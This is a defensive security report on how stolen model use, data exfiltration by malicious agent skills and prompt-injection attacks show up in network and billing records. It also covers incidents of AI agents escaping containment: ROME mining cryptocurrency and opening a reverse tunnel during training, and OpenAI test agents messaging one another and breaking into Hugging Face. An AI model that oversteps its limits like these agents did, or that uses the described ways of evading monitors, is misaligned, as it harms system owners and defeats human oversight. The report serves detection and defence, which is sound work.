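### Stolen model use

LLMjacking, the theft of model use, requires either a stolen account key or a server that its owner left open. The security company Sysdig says that on 12 June 2026 it observed an attacker using an exposed model as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool.

Symantec, another security company, described a larger tool of this kind in a report that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 21 October 2026. Its researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. During the summer, the tool's operators sent the honeypot their complete working prompt, apparently believing that a real model would carry it out. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the request defined about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet,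 breaking into websites and copying databases. The prompt also told the model to install cryptocurrency miners and to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

A day later, a request from a different address asked the model to decode a string containing a compressed script. The script would download XMRig, compile it if necessary and hide it in a folder belonging to camera video software. The honeypot ran neither the tools nor the script, so Symantec learned what the attackers intended but got no resource readings from an infected machine. If the script did compile the miner, processor use would probably look like an ordinary software build at first, but then stay high after the build finished.

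The honeypot recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Help Net Security reports that most were searches for model servers, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed configuration files. The total indicates how much unwanted traffic an open AI service attracts, but not how common this tool is. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec did not say how many attackers there were or how many break-ins succeeded.

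The owner of the stolen model pays for the tool's planning, while its scanning and mining, according to Infosecurity Magazine, involve separate victims. The model's owner would see higher token use but no miner, and the owner of a machine used for mining would see a constant processor load but no change in their model bill. A detection rule that requires both signs in the same place would miss both victims.

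When a key is stolen, the main sign is the provider's token count, but its usefulness depends on how many tokens the thief uses. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig says that an attacker using 2 billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, while a more modest one may "fly under the radar". At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, 2 billion tokens would cost $2,000 a day, about as much as 200 average sessions in Zhu and colleagues' collection. That would be obvious at a small company but might pass for a busy day at a large one. A thief who used 2 million tokens would add only $2, too little to trigger an alarm on total spending.

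Comparing the provider's bill with the operator's own session records can reveal both large and small thefts of model use. If the provider bills for 50 million tokens in a day and the operator's sessions account for 38 million, the other 12 million need an explanation, even if 50 million is a normal total. This works best when every agent has its own key, because the operator can then also tell which key to cancel. It doesn't help when a compromised agent does an attacker's work inside one of its regular sessions, since those tokens appear in both records.

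Token use gives further clues. Zenity Labs found attackers who had taken over exposed model servers between March and May, and Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that one of them sent a message of 140,000 characters, or about 35,000 tokens at four characters per token, to load an attack tool. A request of this size is more suspicious when it comes from an unfamiliar caller with no earlier conversation. A healthy agent can send far more than that late in a long session, but its conversation usually takes many steps to grow so long. If an agent sent a prompt of that length at each of 100,000 steps, it would use 3.5 billion input tokens. The number of steps would also stand out, since very few healthy sessions make even 1,500 tool calls.

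The ratio of input to output tokens is less helpful because healthy agents read hundreds of tokens for each one they write, and a stolen model that drives an attack agent probably has a similar ratio.

A self-hosted model has no token bill, so theft shows up as busier processors, higher power use and slower replies for legitimate users. The server first processes the whole prompt, which can fully occupy a GPU for a while if the prompt is long, and then generates its answer one token at a time. The inference load stops when the requests stop, while a miner's load continues, so the two should look different on a graph. But stolen inference looks just like legitimate inference because the server is doing the same work, and telling them apart requires examining the requests.

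A list of callers can reveal stolen model use before resource readings do. In a case from Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent*, the attacker first sent a handful of requests to find out which models the server had installed, then one that defined 150 tools. The first requests would barely have registered as load, but a list of callers would have included an unfamiliar address. According to Infobae, Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default. On a server left that way, no account or key identifies the caller, so the defender has to rely on the address each request came from.

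## How does exfiltration show up in outbound traffic?

A data thief may need an agent's network connection for less than a second, whereas a cryptocurrency miner has to run for hours to earn anything. How clearly a theft shows in the traffic depends mostly on how much data leaves. Suppose one compromised agent copies a 5 GB customer database to an outside server, and another sends out a 2 KB file of access keys, the strings that programs use in place of passwords. The average session in Li and colleagues' collection moved about 33 MB, so the database copy equals the traffic of roughly 150 sessions, while the key file equals about 0.006% of one session's traffic.

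Losing the key file can be as serious as losing the database. If one of the keys opens the database, the thief can use another machine to copy all 5 GB, and none of that traffic will pass through the agent's sandbox.

### Destination

Uncompromised agents often visit new sites, but exfiltration usually adds a destination that the agent has no need to contact for its task, whether it sends 2 KB there or 5 GB. In a small theft, this destination may be the only change in the traffic.

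A destination's purpose is more informative than whether the agent has contacted it before, since flagging every new destination would raise too many alarms during ordinary work. An agent repairing a Python library has good reason to contact a documentation site for the first time, but little reason to contact a service that collects messages for anonymous users. Somebody has to classify destinations by purpose, and newly created ones often haven't been classified yet.

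Sometimes the new destination replaces an expected one. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that routed an agent's queries through an attacker-controlled relay. The attacker could read everything that passed through, including session tokens, which prove that a user has logged in. The outbound traffic showed queries going to the relay instead of the real service, with no separate upload.

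### Bytes sent

A healthy agent's regular uploads go to its model's provider. A bulk theft adds a large upload to some other destination.

| Compared with | 5 GB database | 2 KB key file |
|---|---|---|
| An average session (33 MB) | 150 times as much | 0.006% |
| An average software session (65 MB) | 77 times as much | 0.003% |
| An average flow (0.38 MB) | 13,000 times as much | 0.5% |
| Sending time at 100 megabits per second | About 7 minutes | Under a millisecond |

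The averages include downloads, so the database copy would stand out even more against uploads alone. An attacker could spread the copy over 30 days, sending 167 MB a day, about as much as five average sessions. At a company that runs 100 sessions a day, total traffic would rise by only 5%. The total sent to that one destination would still reach 5 GB by the end of the month, so it helps to count bytes per destination over weeks.

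An alarm on traffic volume cannot catch the key file leaving, because the file is often smaller than the certificates a server sends to prove its identity when a program opens an encrypted connection.

### Ratio of bytes sent to bytes received

An agent receives far more data from most sites than it sends, since a short request brings back a whole page. But it typically sends its model's provider far more text than it gets back. An alarm based on the whole session's ratio of sent to received data would therefore react mainly to traffic with the provider.

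The ratio is more useful when calculated separately for each destination. If an agent sends 5 GB to a server and receives only confirmations, the connection is clearly an upload, and few tasks require a large upload to anyone except the provider, a code host or the operator's own storage. The ratio also varies between ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues found that the inbound share of data was 27.7% higher when agents assessed scientific evidence than when they answered general questions, although both tasks involve searching, reading and writing an answer.

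Stealing the database sends out more bytes than come back, but stealing the key file could do the reverse. The thief's server may send more bytes in certificates than it receives in keys, which makes the theft look like a small download.

### Timing

Data theft during a tool call is hard to spot because it adds only a little to a burst of traffic that would have happened anyway. Suspicious traffic is much easier to identify when no session is running.

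*From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a betting-odds skill that opened a remote-control connection as soon as the agent loaded its script, even if only to read the help text. The connection could stay open after the agent had finished. Another skill, wake-up, contained instructions for the agent to contact an outside server every four hours to fetch further instructions and upload data. VirusTotal thinks wake-up may be an art project, while *ClawdPwned*, an audit of OpenClaw skills, lists it as likely malicious, but the connections would look the same either way.

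Security teams call regular check-ins of this kind beacons. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) tested whether RITA, a tool that searches for beacons, would flag simulated MCP tool calls. RITA scores traffic from 0 to 1 based on how much the intervals between connections vary and how lopsided their distribution is. All eleven kinds of traffic in the test scored 0, including two that imitated malware.

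Sohail attributes the malware's scores to the short runs, which each lasted 60 seconds and left fewer than 12 connection records, too few for RITA to score. Sohail attributes the agents' scores to irregular pauses while a model reasons. That is plausible in general, but the test doesn't establish it, because the agent runs were just as short and one highly regular agent profile also scored 0. A longer test might well give different scores, but a thief who uploads a file only once would still leave no regular timing for such a tool to find.

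### Protocol

Healthy agents mostly use HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol, on its standard port, 443. They also use DNS, and some use SSH, an encrypted remote login protocol, to reach code repositories. The betting-odds skill instead connected to a numeric address on port 13338 and ran a command-line session over it. A coding sandbox has little reason to do that, so even one such connection deserves investigation.

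A thief who uses HTTPS avoids this sign. Sohail also checked the simulated tool calls with Suricata, an intrusion-detection program, using 44,236 active rules. It raised no useful alarms on encrypted or decrypted traffic. This was mostly correct, because the calls were harmless, but none of the rules matched the format of agent tool calls, so Suricata would probably have missed a call that carried stolen data.

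Even an encrypted connection reveals, in its opening message, which encryption options the program that opened it supports. A method called JA3 condenses the list of options into a fingerprint. If a skill's Python script sends out the keys, its fingerprint may differ from that of the agent's main program. But healthy agents routinely run Python scripts too, and Sohail found no known malware linked to the fingerprint of the Python library in the tests.

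### DNS lookups

An uncompromised agent normally looks up a site's name before connecting to it. A connection to a numeric address without a prior lookup is therefore unusual, although local services can be an exception.

The opposite pattern, many lookups with no connections after them, can mean that data is leaving inside the domain names being looked up. A lookup eventually reaches the server responsible for the domain, which a thief may run. A DNS name has at most 253 characters, so the key file would need at least eight lookups and the database about 20 million. The log would contain long, random-looking names under a single domain. Some legitimate services also generate names like this, so a defender would have to learn which of those services the agents use.

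A skill that sends the key file to a named server over HTTPS causes only one ordinary DNS lookup. The lookup can still help because it shows the destination's name, while the IP address may belong to a hosting company with thousands of customers.

### Skills that steal keys

VirusTotal analysed a weather skill called rankaj that closely resembles the 2 KB example. It gives the user a real forecast from Open-Meteo, a public weather service, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. It also reads the file where OpenClaw users typically keep the keys to their model accounts and other services. It then sends the keys and the weather data together to an address at webhook.site, a public service that displays whatever arrives at a given address.

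VirusTotal says the traffic looks like a standard exchange with a web service. Its size and format do seem standard, but a weather skill has no reason to contact webhook.site. A defender who knows what the skill is for could recognise the theft from the destination alone.

*ClawdPwned* assessed 2,556 OpenClaw skills against OWASP's list of risks and judged 49 likely malicious, including one that collected full credit card details. It reports that the most common mechanism in malicious skills was the disclosure of sensitive information, at 92.4%. No whole number out of 49 gives that percentage, so it must be based on a count of something other than those skills. The total of 49 is a count of suspicious skills and is weak evidence of how many thefts took place.

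Two other groups ran skills in sandboxes and recorded how the skills behaved. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) looked for leaked keys and passwords. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) looked for malicious behaviour of any kind.

| Audit | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 (likely) | 1.9% |
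| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 | 83 | 0.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

VirusTotal's figure is far higher. After analysing just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills, it reported that a single publisher was responsible for 314 malicious ones, about a tenth of those analysed. The shares depend heavily on the marketplace and on how much proof each group required. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only after observing it behave maliciously, so their figure is a minimum.

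The sandbox tests better show what a network sensor would have to find. Chen and colleagues found 68 skills that actively sent credentials to attackers. Liu and colleagues found some means of exfiltration in 90 of the 157 malicious skills they collected. They also catalogued behaviour that the skills' descriptions did not disclose, 47.2% of which was undocumented network destinations. Comparing a skill's connections with its documentation, as Unit 42 recommends, would therefore address about half of this hidden behaviour.

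A short trial before installation may miss the theft. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 suspicious skills that had done nothing malicious in a 60-second sandbox test and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not gone off in that time. Marketplace screening can also miss malicious skills. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five that OpenClaw's marketplace had not blocked, two of which delivered data-stealing programs for Macs. Some earlier skills had set up scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attacker's server after the user removed the skill, so a defender has to keep watching the machine as well as the agent.

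### Exfiltration through permitted services

A thief can steal data through a service the agent already uses, so that no new destination appears in the agent's traffic. The security company Koi found an imitation of Postmark's MCP server that sent email through Postmark, an email delivery service, and added a hidden copy of every message for an outside address. An agent that used it contacted the same mail service as before, and the extra address would have added only a few dozen bytes to each request. Postmark then delivered the copies from its own network.

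Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 messages leaked every day, but this relies on guesses, including one that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Koi also says that users had come to trust the tool over 15 harmless versions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, a defender would have had two days of harmless traffic to use as a baseline.

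Attackers can also exfiltrate data through chat services. Unit 42 describes an early group of skills that sent private keys for cryptocurrency wallets out through Telegram. OpenClaw users can instruct their agents over Telegram, and for those who do, connections to the service are normal.

In August 2025, attackers put malicious code into Nx, a software build tool. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports in *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) that the code searched for credentials and posted them to GitHub under the victims' accounts. Developers upload to GitHub all the time, so the destination and account would have looked normal. GitGuardian (2025) reports that the malware also tried to use AI command-line tools on victims' machines to find secrets.

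On 28 August, the attackers used stolen GitHub keys to make private repositories public. The code was already on GitHub, so this step required no upload from the victims' networks, and their sensors had nothing to record. The security company Wiz counted more than 190 affected users and organisations and more than 3,000 repositories (The Hacker News, 2025).

Traffic to the model's provider is especially hard to monitor, because a healthy agent sends the provider file contents throughout a session. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025) disclosed in October that a malicious document could lead Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to upload private data to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own file service. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, an attacker could take multiple files of up to 30 MB each. One file of that size would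 nearly double the traffic of an average session, and the 5 GB database would need 167 of them. A large theft would therefore still show in traffic volume, but the key file would not stand out from normal requests.

Anthropic first treated the report as a matter of model safety, but accepted on 30 October that security researchers should report such flaws. In January 2026, Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the company Prompt Armor had found a similar flaw in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. By default, Cowork limited outbound traffic to an allowlist of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was changing Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files.

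An attacker can also steal a large file while the agent sends out very little data. Willison (2026) noted that Microsoft OneDrive can create download links that need no further login, and that a successful prompt injection could leak them. A link might be a few hundred bytes. The attacker would then download the file directly from Microsoft, and so could steal even a 5 GB database stored on OneDrive without a visible rise in the customer's outbound traffic.

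### Summaries and agents in a provider's cloud

An agent can read a lot of data and send out only the valuable part. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT connected to a user's Gmail, using an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox, the agent also picked out details such as names and addresses and sent them to the attacker in a web request. The request would have been only slightly longer than a normal one, and searching the traffic for copies of whole emails would have found none.

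The customer's sensors could not have recorded the request, because the agent sent it from OpenAI's servers. Radware sells protection for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in stressing what ordinary monitoring misses, but this limitation follows from where the agent ran. OpenAI received the report on 18 June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

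Radware contrasts this with EchoLeak, an earlier flaw in which the data did cross the customer's network. The data went to a Microsoft Teams address that the organisation trusted, which forwarded it to the attacker. A sensor at the network boundary would have recorded that request, but the destination would have looked legitimate.

### What a defender can still check

Data sent to a permitted service may still go to the wrong account. Encryption usually hides the account from a network sensor, but the service's records can contain it. Koi advises users of the malicious mail tool to search their email logs for the hidden recipient. For uploads to a model provider, a defender could compare the network log with the records of the operator's account. If the log shows a 30 MB upload that is missing from those records, the file probably went to someone else's account. This kind of check would not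 have caught the Nx theft, because the stolen credentials went to the victims' own accounts. A defender would have needed to look for unexpected new repositories or private ones that had become public.

A defender who can read the content of outbound traffic can detect a theft whatever its destination. Chen and colleagues gave each skill fake keys with a unique marker so they could trace any leaked key to the skill responsible. An operator can similarly plant a decoy key that no tool is set up to use, since an uncompromised agent has no reason to send it anywhere. The decoy doesn't help if a thief takes only customer records, and a summary or a simple re-encoding of the data can remove the marker.

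The order of events can also be suspicious. Reading a key file and sending a web request are each ordinary, but a weather skill that does one after the other needs explaining. Of the 157 malicious skills Liu and colleagues studied, 58 had code for both collecting credentials and sending data out. The odds of sending data out were 2.2 times as high for skills that collected credentials as for those that didn't. Because the comparison included only malicious skills, it can't show how well the combination separates them from harmless ones.

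Chen and colleagues' results suggest that sending out credentials is a poor sign that a skill is harmful. Their reviewers examined 1,099 skills that sent out credentials in normal use and judged 907 of them harmless, because the skills' documented jobs required it. For example, a program that uses a paid service has to send its key to that service. A useful alarm would therefore have to match each key to its service and go off only when the key is sent somewhere else.

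Reading the sensitive data may also leave no record. Programs often receive keys through environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Li et al. (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that reading these variables leaves no trace in file-access logs, so the defender sees only the data being sent.

To find unapproved agents, Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that triggers when a process looks up a language model's address and then starts a shell. A similar rule for exfiltration could trigger when a read of sensitive data is followed by a connection to an unfamiliar destination. The difficult part would be choosing the time limit between the two events, because an agent can read a file early in a session and keep its contents in the conversation for hours.

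### Whether to decrypt the traffic

A company can inspect encrypted traffic by routing it through a gateway that its machines trust. The gateway decrypts each connection, examines the traffic and encrypts it again before sending it on. In Sohail's tests, this exposed the commands, database queries and file paths inside tool calls, which is much of what a defender needs to recognise a theft.

Decrypting traffic at the gateway would also expose working keys, customers' records and employees' questions to their assistants, and an intruder who took over the gateway could read all of them. Li and colleagues want methods that audit agents without inspecting private content. An operator can limit the exposure by decrypting only the connections from agents' sandboxes and leaving employees' browsing alone. That works well for an agent that runs software tests, but less well for an assistant that reads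 somebody's mail.

Leaving traffic encrypted doesn't guarantee privacy either. Weiss and colleagues, cited by Canale and Soulis, used the lengths of encrypted fragments to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. A company that studies packet sizes to detect data theft could learn similar things about its staff, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their methods carry this risk.

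Another objection to decryption is the work it requires. The gateway has to process every byte, each sandbox has to trust the gateway's certificate, and some programs won't connect through it. Suricata raised no alerts on Sohail's decrypted traffic, so a company would also have to write its own rules before decryption became useful. Those rules should be easier to write for MCP tool calls than for web traffic in general, because MCP tool calls have a regular format with named fields.

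Recording tool calls inside the agent's software, before encryption, would take less work. VirusTotal recommends logging every tool call and outbound request. But an attacker who controls the machine can alter logs kept on it, and a log of tool calls omits anything a background program sends on its own. A gateway can catch that traffic if the sandbox has no other route out.

Sohail proposes that agents label their connections so that a gateway can recognise agent traffic without decrypting it. A company could then decrypt less of its other traffic. But the labels would depend on cooperation, and a malicious script could leave them off.

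## How were real cases first noticed?

The most detailed accounts of agents misbehaving on real systems come from a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, from Hugging Face and from OpenAI. In all three cases, the first useful alarm came from general security monitoring, and nobody knew at first whose agent had set it off, or even that an agent was involved. Even after a quick alarm, the response was sometimes slow. OpenAI received one alert a day after its agents broke into an internal service, but took eight more days to shut it down.

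### Firewall alerts during ROME's training

ROME, the research agent that its developers caught mining cryptocurrency, runs on a 30-billion-parameter model. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' technical report, describes its training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task in a sandbox, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. The team's sandbox manager can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and applies a network policy to each.

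Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, and the team held an urgent meeting. Some alerts were for attempts to reach the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected an ordinary security incident, such as a mistake in the outbound network rules or an intruder.

The violations then recurred during several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. That is a little odd for an intruder's miner, which would normally run continuously or restart on a schedule, like the malware Akamai analysed. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system measurements and training traces, the records of what the model did in each episode. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with specific episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The team found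 in the logs of those episodes that the agent had started the tool calls that led to the connections.

The logs are much stronger evidence than the timing. When thousands of sandboxes run at once, nearly every alert would coincide with some agent's tool call. A logged command that opens the suspicious connection ties the alert to one agent.

*Let It Flow* singles out two of the agent's actions. In the first, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel lets a computer at the other end send commands back to the machine. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't prevent this, because the machine inside starts the connection. In a flow log, the tunnel would probably appear as a long-lasting SSH connection to an address that no task required.

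The second action was mining on GPUs that the team had set aside for training. The task prompts contained no instructions to mine or open a tunnel, and the agent didn't need to do either to finish its work.

The team says its training curves were not the first sign of trouble. These curves show the model's scores over time, and an agent that finishes its task while also mining can still score well. GPU readings might not have helped much either, because large swings in GPU use were normal. ROME's training system moves GPUs between running agents and updating the model, and some GPUs sit partly idle while the slowest episodes finish.

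A network alarm also has an advantage if the mining was brief. The team says the stage in which agents attempt their tasks can last hundreds of seconds. If a miner stopped when its episode ended, it would have run for only a few minutes at a time. An alarm triggered only by hours of constant load would have missed it, but a firewall can flag a connection to a mining pool as soon as it opens.

### What remains unknown about ROME

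*Let It Flow* doesn't report the date of the first alert, how long the mining lasted, how much the agent mined or how many episodes were involved. The team published neither the raw logs nor the firewall's alarm rules, so readers can't tell whether the "traffic patterns consistent with cryptomining-related activity" included a readable login to a mining pool, which would be close to proof, or only weaker evidence, such as a long quiet connection. The team analysed its logs statistically and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three categories, but the paper gives no counts for any of them.

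The team reports no outside attacker and attributes the behaviour to the agent. The published evidence supports that explanation but doesn't quite rule out an attacker, because instructions hidden in a training task's files could have led to the same tool calls and alerts.

Two more facts would help to settle this: who owned the outside computer that accepted the reverse tunnel, and who owned the wallet that the mining pool would pay. *Let It Flow* identifies neither owner. Some public services accept tunnels from anyone, and an agent could create a wallet by itself, so an unfamiliar address would not prove that an attacker was involved. But if the wallet belonged to a person, the team's explanation would be much harder to defend.

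The incident attracted little attention until March 2026. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the technical report appeared in December and the team revised it in January, but the story spread only after Alexander Long, founder of the AI research company Pluralis, posted the passage on X. Neither Alibaba nor the lead author, Weixun Wang, immediately answered The Block's questions, and Axios also received no immediate reply. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers responded to the incident by tightening restrictions on the model and changing its training.

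The Block writes that the agent apparently decided more computing power and money would help with its tasks, a motive the team does not give. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use during reinforcement learning and quotes none of the agent's reasoning. Several readers made this objection in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*. One of them noticed that the incident appears in the part of the technical report about preparing training data, and suspected that a stronger model producing training examples for ROME had done the mining. The passage refers to reinforcement learning, which counts against this reading, but its wording is unclear enough that the doubt is reasonable.

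Another commenter quoted a statement posted on X and attributed it to Alibaba. It conflicts with the technical report on almost every point.

| | *Let It Flow* | Statement attributed to Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Did not call for mining or a tunnel | A security audit of unusual CPU use on a server |
| Mining | Took GPU capacity away from training and raised costs | A simulated miner, started to create a suspicious process |
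| Effects outside the sandbox | Probes of the internal network and a tunnel to an outside address | None |
| Detection | Firewall alerts that the team first took for an ordinary incident | Safety monitoring caught it immediately |

The two accounts may describe different incidents. A simulated miner could raise processor use without contacting a mining pool, but then the firewall would have had no mining traffic to flag. A simulation that did contact a pool could explain the alerts, but would hardly explain the lost GPU capacity or the tunnel. The technical report is the better source because the team published it under its own name, while the statement is known here only through a forum comment. But nobody outside the team appears to have checked the logs, so the ROME case is good evidence that a firewall can be the first to catch an agent, and much weaker evidence about what the agent was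 doing.

### How Hugging Face found an intruder

Hugging Face runs a public site where developers share AI models and datasets. On Thursday 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous agent system earlier that week. It did not yet know which model the system used. The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from a test of hacking ability.

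Hugging Face's servers constantly produce security records, most of them harmless. A language model picks out the ones that need attention. The company says that no single record revealed the intrusion. It found the intruder by recognising that several signals were connected.

SANS, a security training organisation, likewise describes the intruder's early exploration as a series of low-confidence probes. Weak signals like these can be combined into a strong one. Suppose three kinds of odd event each occur by chance on a given server on one day in 50. If they were unrelated, all three would occur on the same day only once in 125,000 days. In practice they are often related, because one software update can cause all three, so they would coincide much more often than that. A language model may help if it can also read about the update and recognise the harmless explanation.

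Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't list the signals or give the system's false alarm rate, so the case shows that language-model sorting worked once at one company, but not how much work it creates on a normal day.

SANS instead concludes from the weak probes that companies should set out plenty of decoys, because even one probe of a decoy is suspicious.

### Timing and reconstruction

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its count of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of about 163 actions an hour over four and a half days.

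The agents were inside Hugging Face for only part of that time, roughly two and a half days according to a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Counting back from the last action, they would have got in early on Saturday 11 July, which agrees with OpenAI's dates for the compromise. The first disclosure gives no hour for the detection. If "earlier this week" meant Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, Hugging Face noticed between two and five days after the agents got in.

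Hugging Face recovered the 17,600 actions from the agents' own logs, which were still on a code sandbox the agents had used, so the figure is not a count of alarms. Few victims get such a complete record of what an intruder did, and Hugging Face's own sensors may have registered only part of the activity at the time. The actions also came from many short-lived sandboxes, so an alarm that counts suspicious events per source might have found only a few from each one.

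Hugging Face used other language-model agents to analyze the log. They rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to process real attack commands because their safety rules could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company. Both Hugging Face and SANS advise defenders to have a suitable local model ready before they need it.

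The agents did much of their work over a weekend. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone "in minutes, any day of the week". This suggests weekend alerts had been slower to reach a person, although the disclosure doesn't include how long any alert waited.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarises a talk in which OpenAI said the agents went from one compromised container to full control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. If an alert arrives on Saturday morning and nobody reads it until Monday, an intruder this fast will already have finished.

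### Signs that the intruder was an agent

Elastic, a security software company, lists habits that Hugging Face's responders noticed in the intruder's activity. The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes within seconds, as though parallel agents were doing the same work or one had lost track of what it had done. It also followed skilled steps with malformed or pointless commands. Its searches contained the names of benchmark tests, which revealed what the agents were after.

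Responders can use these signs to identify what kind of intruder they are dealing with, but the signs are a poor way to detect an intrusion. Zheng and colleagues found that healthy coding agents also repeat themselves. Elastic recommends using the signs only as context for stronger evidence, such as a process that reads credentials or contacts an unusual destination.

Elastic also matched the stages of the intrusion to detection rules in its own products and replayed the attack using mock data based on public reports. This is a weak test because Elastic already knew what the attack looked like when it chose the rules. A fair test would apply rules written before July to Hugging Face's actual records and count false alarms as well as detections.

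The agents had obtained several credentials and some internal data by the time Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion. OpenAI later found that they had run code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Elastic, the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to hacking tests, held in five datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

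### OpenAI's earlier alarms

The agents came from ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes a series of signals that began almost two months before the company understood what was happening.

| Date | Signal | Response |
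|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal package service failed, and an alert followed | OpenAI took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
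| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI investigated and stopped the evaluation |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

In a port sweep, a machine tries numbered entry points on other machines to find out which services answer. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, but the evaluation continued. The alert may have seemed harmless because such a test is bound to produce traffic that looks like hacking. The responders also needed to establish whether ExploitGym was allowed to scan that part of the network.

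The failure on 4 July was a resource signal, because the agents had used the package service so heavily for days that it became unavailable. The alert the next day led responders to an administrator-level compromise that had begun on 26 June. An outage is a late warning, since the load must already have exceeded what the service could handle. An alarm comparing daily requests with a normal day's might have gone off earlier, but OpenAI's report doesn't give the daily counts needed to check this.

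OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents had internet access again. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the importance of the messages between agents, even though another team had seen some of them around 26 May. The signals from May, June and July all involved the same package service. OpenAI had much of the information it needed to connect them, but that information was spread across several weeks and several groups of people.

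The alert that exposed the attack came on 19 July, six days after the last action in Hugging Face's timeline. It concerned the agents' attempts to gain more control over OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says were not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. A rule that checked only for data leaving OpenAI's network would not have raised the alert.

Even then, OpenAI did not immediately connect its agents with the intrusion. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its responders had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies had to compare their evidence because Hugging Face could describe the attack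 but not identify the attacker, and OpenAI had the agents' files but no record from Hugging Face.

All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend, as did much of the activity at Hugging Face. Three alerts are too few to show a pattern, and OpenAI doesn't blame weekend staffing. But agents work at the same speed every day, so over time about two-sevenths of the alerts about them will arrive on weekends, when most offices are closed.

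Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This may be true, but OpenAI had switched off some of those safeguards for the evaluation to measure the models' full abilities.

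Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to review only events between 7 and 13 July. The account of the alarms in May and June, and of how staff responded, therefore depends on OpenAI's own report.

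### Outside access that continued for weeks

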